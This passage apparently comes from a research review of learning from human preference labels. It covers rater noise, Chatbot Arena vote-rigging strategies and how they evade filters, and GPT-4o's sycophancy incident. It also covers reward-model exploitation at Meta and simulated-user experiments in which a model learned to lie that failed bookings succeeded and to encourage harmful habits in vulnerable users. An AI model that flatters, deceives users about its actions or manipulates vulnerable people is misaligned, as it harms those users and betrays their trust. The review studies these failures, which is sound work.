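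One proposal is to show annotators some pairs twice and check whether their answers match. If careful judgements match 95% of the time and guesses 50%, an annotator who is careful on 80% of pairs will match on 86%. The company can pay a fixed bonus when the match rate exceeds a threshold, or pay in proportion to the match rate. Proportional pay approaches the ideal contract faster as the number of repeated pairs grows. Quadrupling that number cuts the shortfall to a quarter under proportional pay, but only to about 44% under a fixed bonus.

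Checking whether raters repeat their earlier answers rewards consistency, and a rater with an agenda can be perfectly consistent. The check may even encourage raters to exaggerate their preferences. A rater who picks A 73% of the time, judging independently each time, matches their own earlier answer on only 61% of repeated pairs, while a rater who always picks A matches on all of them.

Ordinary users have no contract. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating the quality of each user's judgements from differences in performance between models, then using that estimate to filter or weight the user's data.

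### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Developers have a stake in the result because a high rank is good publicity. Rigged votes on the site change a model's rank, not its training, but they show how people with a stake could manipulate a system that learns from pairwise votes.

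Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated vote rigging offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. The simplest strategy is to vote for the target model whenever it appears, but on the live site, with over 190 models, it appears in only about 1% of comparisons. They therefore also rigged votes in comparisons without the target. This can work because all Bradley-Terry scores are linked, so a vote against a close rival, or for a model that the target has often beaten, can also help the target. Their strongest strategy is to cast whichever vote in each comparison most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked just above it.

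When the attacker knew the models' identities and had 20,000 new votes, rigging every vote raised the target model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for the simplest strategy. A few hundred votes were enough for smaller gains. The target rose by 5 or 6 places even if it never appeared in the new comparisons. In a more realistic test with 25 models, the attacker had to identify each model from its writing, which a trained classifier did correctly almost 80% of the time. The strongest strategy still raised the target by 5 places on average.

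Min and colleagues also tested three filters:

| Filter | Effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who repeat the same vote many times | Removed 80% of the gain from abstaining unless the target appears | Random votes avoid it |
| Flag users whose votes differ from the normal pattern | Caught random voting and the strongest strategy | Casting about 20% of votes normally cut detection to 20% and the gain in rank by less than 15% |
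| Discard wins by a model with less than a 30% expected chance | Gains of 6 to 7 places remained | Also discards honest votes for the underdog |

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study made with the site's developers, estimates the cost of the simplest strategy. In simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to get enough comparisons that included the target model. Without safeguards, the attacker's main cost was training a classifier, at about $440. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would pay about $2.20 for each new prompt, and the total would be roughly $450,000.

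Researchers from the two studies told the site about the problem in August and September 2024. In early 2025 the site said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. It already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding reCAPTCHA and logins. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site also limits votes per internet address and removes duplicate prompts.

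It is less clear which safeguards are in force now. Arena (2026) publishes its ranking code and some of its data so outsiders can check the results, and requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. But its leaderboard policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, doesn't mention bot checks, logins or vote limits. Under the policy, Arena also shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. Dishonest users could therefore influence training as well as rankings, but neither rigging study tested this.

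## Do real raters behave as the theory assumes?

Most raters have nothing to gain by lying, but their labels can still violate the assumptions behind the guarantees. People answer the same question differently on different days, choose between responses they barely care about, or pass the work to a chatbot. Researchers have measured some of these habits but can only guess at others.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

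In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each question described the patients by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, life years gained and past violent crimes. A session had 60 pairs, and sessions were up to three days apart. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

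On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time. The 20% figure is higher than it looks because the researchers counted departures from whichever answer was more common. Someone who tossed a coin on six to ten showings would depart from that answer only 34% to 38% of the time on average.

Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and they changed more often when the features were evenly split. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how hard each person found each pair by fitting weights to that person's other answers and comparing the two patients' scores under those weights. Answers were less stable when the scores were closer. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more.

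All of this is consistent with a fixed reward. Under Bradley-Terry, a person with a constant reward gap of 1.4 picks the less favoured option 20% of the time, and with a gap of 2.75, 6% of the time. The model also predicts that close pairs produce the most changes. To find real drift, the researchers had to look at the rule behind the answers.

They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs. Sixty answers are few for estimating eight weights, so two sessions' models would disagree somewhat even if the person's rule stayed the same. That error should be about as large after one day as after ten, but agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew. This suggests that people's rules did change, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

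Keswani and colleagues then divided people by how stable their answers and fitted models were. Those with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or getting tired. Those whose answers and models were both unstable kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. The reported correlation between session number and this shift is high (0.74), but the measure is a running total of squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall.

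Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained small networks on each person's own choices, using an approach adapted from DPO. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points.

Those differences could come from random answers alone, which no model can predict. A better test of drift is whether predictions get worse with time. The researchers trained on one session and predicted later ones, and in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group rose with the number of questions since training. Random answers at a constant rate would not cause this rise, but a changing rule or increasing fatigue would.

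The study is therefore evidence that laypeople's hypothetical moral choices drift modestly over days. It doesn't show how opinions of chatbot responses change over months. Keswani and colleagues also point out that the right remedy depends on why people's answers change. Discounting old labels suits people who have changed their minds, while correcting for noise suits people who answer carelessly.

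### Judging a response after using it

Raters usually judge a response before acting on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot conversation on a five-point scale, then asked again when a related email appeared. Over two weeks, eight participants gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those.

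Interviews suggested some reasons why raters changed their ratings. One participant had confidently shared ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then lowered the rating after learning from a colleague that the policy no longer applied. The participant wanted a correct answer both times but had better information the second time. The first rating was a mistake, but a drift algorithm would treat the lower one as a new preference.

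The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Its p-value of 0.045 comes from one of five tests, and a standard correction for five tests would require a value below 0.01. The second prompt also asked participants whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to change their ratings.

### Is there a preference behind every label?

Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people also do this when they rate AI responses. They used the PRISM ratings and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Both datasets contain scores rather than pairwise choices.

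The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs among 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). An appendix with a much wider pool of PRISM pairs gives 55%, so the rate depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

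| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| A measurement problem, such as careless reading | 4 (9%) | Scores of 47 and 1 for a response that only repeated the prompt |
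| A real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing with a political statement |

These percentages don't show how common each cause is in ordinary data, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for a difference of at least 15 points. The sorting also depended on their judgement of which content people could have preferences about. They considered a stable preference about greetings implausible, so all 18 cases with generic content unsurprisingly ended up in the first row.

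Someone who scores a response 87 one day and 54 the next might prefer it to the same alternative both times, so a changed score need not mean a changed choice. A rater with no preference between two greetings still fits Bradley-Terry, with a reward gap of 0. That rater's labels add little information, but they bias the model only if something irrelevant, such as wording or position on the screen, decides the choice.

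PluriHarms gives some evidence that wording affects scores. It contains three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to make the same request in different words. When the same person scored both prompts in a pair, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average scores were 80 and 65, so one wording seemed more dangerous to the group as a whole. Adding more raters would not remove such a difference. But raters may have noticed a real difference in what the prompts asked for.

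### Choices that raters don't recognise

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested actual pairwise choices. Fifty people recruited online compared AI responses, then explained each choice on a second page. Four times per person, that page secretly presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person who had chosen an answer connecting the name "morning star" with Venus then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

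The experiment shows that a plausible written explanation is weak evidence that a rater held the preference it explains. It doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are arbitrary, because the second page showed only one response and participants had to notice the swap from memory. Someone can have good reasons for a choice and still forget the text. Labelling platforms also record the original choice, which the swap did not affect.

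Raters' uncertain choices may affect a reward model more than the small reward gaps between the responses suggest. Wu trained a small reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with 30% of the labels reversed. The model's preferred response changed in 40% of cases when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest gaps, and in 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest. The pairs with small gaps resemble those on which Keswani's participants changed their answers most. But Wu reversed every selected label, whereas an undecided rater reverses only some, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from indecision.

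A developer could easily overlook such damage. When Wu reversed a random 10% of labels, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also compared consistent and inconsistent raters in PluriHarms. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation within random groups of the same person's scores, so a lower ratio means a more consistent rater. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than those above it.

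The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings more lenient. But their measure of inconsistency doesn't use repeated questions, and a careful rater can look inconsistent on it. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about weapons a score of 90, while another gives 20 to a question about medieval swords and 90 to a request for bomb-making instructions. The second rater's scores vary more and have a lower average, but that rater may have read the prompts more closely. The 13-point difference could therefore partly reflect a difference between people who judge by topic and people who judge each prompt.

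Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only consistent raters and for 11 when they drew only inconsistent ones. Removing inconsistent raters therefore changed the verdict on about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts to get 28 prompts, which overstates the effect of filtering. The paper also doesn't report how many verdicts would change between two random draws from the full pool, although close verdicts often would.

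Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain these inconsistencies, because they remain among people who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and because they vary with wording and content. The reactor prompts support this argument, since careless clicking alone would not favour one wording. For the repeated greetings, though, a careless movement of the slider seems at least as likely as a missing preference.

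Another objection is that a better noise model could handle all this, such as one with a separate error rate for each rater. The researchers accept that such a model could fit the data, but argue that the causes call for different remedies. They say a company should discard labels with no preference behind them, ask better questions when people form preferences on the spot, and fix the task when raters misunderstand it. They add that ordinary noise models don't predict that errors will lean towards leniency. The first argument is convincing whatever the exact percentages, but the second relies on the doubtful measure of inconsistency.

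It is also unclear whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model, which Ghafouri and colleagues did not test. They found that demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't use these traits to screen for it when recruiting.

### Can many raters share an error?

Averaging removes errors only if they are unrelated and equally likely to favour either response. But raters often work for the same contractor, with the same instructions, schedules and material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing work could lead many raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

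Let *p₀* be the normal chance that a rater chooses the comforting response. If a share *f* of labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises that chance by δ, the overall share of choices becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

Suppose that 20% of labels come from strained raters, and that strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. If that response would otherwise have won 50% of comparisons, it wins 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the comforting response by 3.3. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias, because the estimated win rate converges to 53%.

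This happens even if each rater's errors are independent of everyone else's. If raters in the same workplace also tend to make the same errors at the same time, the data contain less information than the number of raters suggests. For N raters in groups of *n*, the effective number of independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between raters in the same group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, N_eff is only 48. If each gives one label on an evenly matched pair, the standard error of the winning share rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. An algorithm that assumes independent labels would then be far too confident, and could mistake one contractor's bad week for a change in preferences.

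Shared errors could also exceed what robust algorithms tolerate, even if no rater intended any harm. If strain flipped 3% of a million labels, that would be 30,000 flips, but RCDB tolerates only 1,000 when its operator sets the tolerance at √T.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but report no measurements. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from people who moderate content or label unsafe material. There is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot responses, and nobody has measured ρ for them.

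The plan starts with a pilot on three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers would give each version 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and check whether preference training made the responses more comforting mainly on the distressing topics. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for this model's DPO data, so the pilot can test the measurements but not whether strained people biased the labels. Testing for that bias would require records of what individual raters had read and how their choices changed afterwards. If their choices stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis that strain biases labels would lose support.

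### When the rater is a chatbot

Some labels that companies pay people to provide may come from AI. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarisation task. They give no figure for preference labels. A pairwise choice is harder to check than a summary because a single click contains no writing style to analyse.

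In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on almost 80% of 300 response pairs, while AI annotators agreed with each other on more than 90%. A company that rewards workers for agreeing with each other may therefore favour those who copy a chatbot's answers. Human and AI annotators agreed with each other on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs, so most copied labels would match a person's. On the rest, the data would repeat the chatbot's preferences as if they were the independent opinions of many people.

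A worker who asks a chatbot to check a hunch may find that it simply agrees. When Wu pressed 13 models to abandon a choice they had just made, the median model did so 91% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues adapt peer prediction, the scoring method mentioned earlier, to detect copying. The company has its own AI model label the pairs, then scores each worker in three steps:

1. The worker gains a point for matching a colleague's label on the same pair.
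2. The worker loses a point for matching the colleague's label on a different pair that the company's model labelled the same way.
3. The company averages the results over many pairs.

A worker who copies a similar model agrees with colleagues about equally often in both cases and scores close to zero. A worker who notices something the AI misses agrees with careful colleagues more often on the same pair and gets a positive score.

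The researchers tested the method on 10,461 real comparisons, after replacing some workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and others nearly always gave the most common label. Given one original worker and one cheater, the method ranked the worker higher 85% of the time on average, compared with 65% for counting agreements. As the share of GPT-4 users grew, the older methods got much worse, because those users' labels agreed with each other.

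In this test, the company's model was also GPT-4. If workers use a different model, their labels can remain correlated in ways the company's model doesn't capture. The researchers also had to treat all the original workers as honest, although some may have used AI themselves. The test included only models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate human choices well enough that the method has less to detect.

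### Can users replace paid annotators?

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions, but they don't have to read both. A company also can't easily give them questions with known answers or ask them to repeat a judgement.

*Users as Annotators* suggests comparing responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger one with probability *p*, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

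$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When *p* is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a user who pays attention half the time picks it 62% of the time, and a user who always guesses picks it 50% of the time. After 50 choices, the share of times a user picked the stronger model has a standard error of about 6 to 7 points, so the first two users are hard to tell apart.

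A careless user can also pick the stronger model exactly as often as a careful user with different questions. A careful user picks it 60% of the time if it gives the better answer to 60% of their questions. A user with an attentiveness of 0.2 does the same if it always gives the better answer. The method avoids this problem by assuming that *p* is known and the same for everyone, but a careful user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers would then seem inattentive.

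Cai and Li, who developed the method, tested it on 400 simulated users. They trained one model with DPO on all the labels and another on labels from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points when the users compared responses from two different models, one so much stronger that it won 98% of comparisons. When both responses came from the same model, filtering didn't help. The simulated users followed the formula above by design, so the results don't show whether real users do.

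### Two groups and one reward

Disagreement among raters makes it harder to tell whether a rater is careful, because preference labels often have no true answer, as Liu and colleagues point out. It also means a single reward fitted to everyone can misrepresent both the majority and the minority.

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a short answer to a long one by 2 reward points, and the other 40% prefer the long answer by 2 points. The first group picks the short answer 88% of the time and the second group 12% of the time. The overall share is

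$$0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.12 \approx 0.58$$

A Bradley-Terry fit turns this into a reward gap of 0.31 in favour of the short answer. This is a weak preference, even though both groups have strong ones. If the starting model wrote each answer equally often, training with β = 0.1 would make it write the short one about 96% of the time. The second group would rarely get the answer it wants, and nobody could tell from the fitted reward that anyone strongly objected.

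With three or more responses, a single set of rewards may not reproduce the overall votes. Suppose half the raters follow Bradley-Terry with rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the rest choose at random. A then beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. But Bradley-Terry rewards that fit the first two results imply that A beats C 83% of the time, and more data would not remove this mismatch.

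Now suppose the company changes contractors, and the two groups' shares become 40% and 60%. The short answer's share of votes falls from 58% to 42%, and the fitted gap changes from 0.31 to −0.31. The best option switches, just as it would if people had changed their minds, but no individual's preferences have changed. An algorithm designed to track changing preferences would follow the new raters. That would be right only if the product's users had changed in the same way.

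Some real data fit this picture but don't prove it. In the kidney study, the pooled GPT-2 model made more errors than the individual networks for every group of participants, perhaps because it averaged over different moral views. But the methods also differed in design and training data. Wu's raters agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time, compared with 63% for Bai and colleagues' own researchers. A different pool of raters could explain the lower figure, but so could weak preferences or carelessness.

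### Which guarantees are affected?

| Assumption | Evidence from raters | Affected guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences stay fixed | Keswani and colleagues found answers changing 6–20% of the time, but much of this could be ordinary variation. There are signs of modest drift over days. | Static regret bounds and ordinary DPO no longer describe current preferences. Methods for drift still require limited change. |
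| Every label reflects a preference | Ghafouri and colleagues found large changes in some repeated scores, but selected those cases. Wu found that people rarely noticed swapped choices. | Weak preferences fit Bradley-Terry but require more labels. Effects of wording can bias any method that fits it. |
| Errors are independent | Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, with no measurements. | Bounds that improve with more labels may be too optimistic, and shared errors may exceed RCDB's tolerance. |
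| Labels are human and careful | Zhang and colleagues cite widespread AI use in summarisation, but give no rate for preference labels. *Users as Annotators* tests only simulated users. | The corrected DPO loss fails if errors are more common on some pairs than others. |
| Everyone shares one reward | People often disagree, but the studies don't separate different values from noise. | RLHF and DPO may learn a reward that nobody holds. Suk and Agarwal's tracking rate may fail if the combined preferences break its two conditions. |
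| The pool of raters stays the same | The two-group calculation shows the risk, but not how often it occurs. | Dynamic regret bounds still apply to the current raters, who may not represent the product's users. |

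## What harm does learning from users do when nobody attacks?

A chatbot that learns from its users can get worse even when every rating is honest and nothing outside the chatbot changes people's tastes. Users often rate a reply before they know whether the advice was any good, and the next version learns from that rating. The replies can also change what users believe and want, and therefore how they rate the next version. Someone who poisons feedback on purpose exploits this same loop.

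### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure. On 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

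OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply scores 0.7 points higher overall. If the thumbs signal has 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. These numbers are invented, but they show how a new signal can change which reply scores higher even when the main signal's scores stay the same.

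Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were a weak check because the A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such measures.

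The contents of the update, the test results and the decision to launch are on record, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. Besides the use of user feedback, these included changes to memory and fresher data. The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

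OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and add an optional trial phase for some updates. It planned to correct the training by giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

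### What a thumbs-up leaves out

Experiments and usage data suggest that people approve of some replies that serve them badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic with more critical replies to people discussing personal conflicts. People who received sycophantic replies rated them higher in quality and said they were more likely to return, with both measures rising by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the study's scales. They were also 2.1 points more convinced that they were in the right and 1.4 points less willing to repair the conflict. Thumbs-up feedback would reflect the higher quality rating but not the damage to the relationship.

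Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, including conversations that could distort a user's view of reality and those in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more thumbs-up than average.

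Some users approved messages that Claude had drafted for them but later regretted sending them. However, the higher ratings don't prove that people liked being misled or steered, because these risks are concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, and people who get help with a personal problem may rate more generously.

### How training amplifies a slight preference for agreement

A small bias in honest labels can become a large one in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and ask when training makes the model more likely to endorse it. Let *p* be the chance that the starting model agrees. For the model that exactly maximises the usual objective, their result is equivalent to

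$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing replies}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting replies}}$$

where *r* is the learned reward and β is the strength of the usual penalty.

Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7. A model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the model would agree about 94% of the time.

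Training can also make agreement more common when agreeing replies have a lower average reward than correcting ones. For example, correcting replies might all have a reward of 0, while 90% of agreeing replies have −0.2 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, have 1. The agreeing replies then average −0.08. With a strong penalty (β = 10), training makes agreement slightly less likely. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2,200, because the model concentrates on the charming replies. A developer who compared only average rewards would miss this increase.

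The reward can favour correction on average even when agreement wins most comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, the average reward gap (agreement minus correction) equals the average log-odds of agreement winning, so a few pairs where agreement loses by a wide margin can outweigh many where it wins narrowly. If agreement wins 60% of the votes on nine tenths of the pairs but only 1% on the rest, the average gap is about −0.1.

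Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions produce a more sycophantic reward than independent raters do. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from such people, but nobody has yet tested the conjecture.

To see how common the problem is, the team wrote prompts in which a user responds to a factual question by suggesting a wrong answer or challenging the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They also used best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Raising N increased sycophancy on the prompts where the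 reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

The reward pointed the right way on most prompts, so the overall effect of training depends on how those prompts balance against the rest. In the one comparison of a full RLHF model with its starting version, the RLHF model was more sycophantic. The scored replies were written on instruction, so the share of affected prompts could differ for replies that a model writes without such instructions.

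Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. In the example with a gap of 0.1, a penalty of 0.1 would keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops agreement from increasing while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't test the penalty. A developer would need to reliably detect both the user's mistake and the model's agreement. The model might also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

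### Fifteen generations at Meta

Meta relied mainly on annotators for preferences and gave user signals a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025.

The goal was engagement. Trained annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to those rankings supplied the main reward. Other models predicted user behavior, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up.

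Meta compared each deployed version with the previous one in a seven-day A/B test. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged, and depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Depth alone can mislead, because it can rise simply when casual users leave. Seven of the eight releases improved both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

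The exception was version 12, which raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. Before the A/B test, it had looked like a great success on prompts from user traffic, where the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with a typical 50–65%. On internal prompts, the figure was 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

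They also decided not to use predicted user reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for several reasons besides this failure:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Many thumbs-up came at the end of a conversation, among thanks and goodbyes, which taught the predictor to reward flattery. The team compares this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.
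- The balance of positive and negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role play and image generation, so the predictor could recognise the use instead of judging the reply.
- The predictor relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

The researchers tried five signals and kept only predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up. These two help select example replies for fine-tuning, which limits how far the model can optimize for them.

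The comparisons changed as the product developed. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 ranked 72.5% of that month's pairs correctly, but only 57.2% of October's. A new reward model trained with the October data added ranked 72.1% of October's pairs correctly and 71.5% of September's. If annotators had reversed their preferences, learning the new labels should have lowered accuracy on the old ones. The October drop more likely came from new prompts and new model versions, whose replies differed from those the old reward model had seen.

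Meta's A/B tests caught version 12 because it did poorly on engagement, which they measured. They would not catch a model that kept people talking but left them worse off. None of the reported measures covers users' well-being, so longer chats count the same whether someone enjoys the character's company or is neglecting their friends. Some improvements were plainly useful, such as the fall in violations of a character's instructions from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the seventh generation scored 50.5% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model used as the baseline.

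### Changing the user instead of serving them

The analysis of sycophancy treats people's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets the AI's actions change them. In this model, a person's "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. Every action the AI takes affects the outside world and may also move the person to a different state.

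In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a believer, or keeps him one. Leaving him alone returns him to his original state. His two reward functions are:

| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his original state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given in his state at the time. Leaving him alone for ten rounds earns 100 points. Showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 points in the first round and earns 100 in each of the next nine, for a total of 800. Showing him conspiracy theories gives the higher total whenever there are at least three rounds. The original Bob would rate the ten rounds of conspiracy theories at −1,000 in total.

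The example also shows a gap in dynamic regret, the usual benchmark for algorithms that track changing preferences. Dynamic regret takes each round's preferences as given, even if the learner caused them. After the first round, the AI always picks the option Bob currently likes best, so it has no further regret. Retraining on fresh labels doesn't necessarily help either, because Bob, now a believer, will honestly ask for more of the same.

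The payoffs are invented, and adding them up assumes that a point is worth the same to both versions of Bob. But an early experiment showed language models can learn similar behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In therapy conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for that. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and it treated the others normally.

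An average over all users could easily hide such behaviour. Adding safety data to training did little to stop it, and using another model to filter the conversations sometimes produced subtler manipulation. The simulated users, however, gave feedback that was unusually easy to exploit. The later Claude data show that real people sometimes approve of risky conversations, but they don't show that a deployed model has learned to pick out vulnerable users.

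### Eight definitions of alignment

If preferences can change, a developer has to decide which ones the AI should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table shows what an AI following each answer would do with Bob, starting from his original state and planning over several rounds unless the answer's definition rules that out.

| Definition | Whose preferences count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
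|---|---|---|---|
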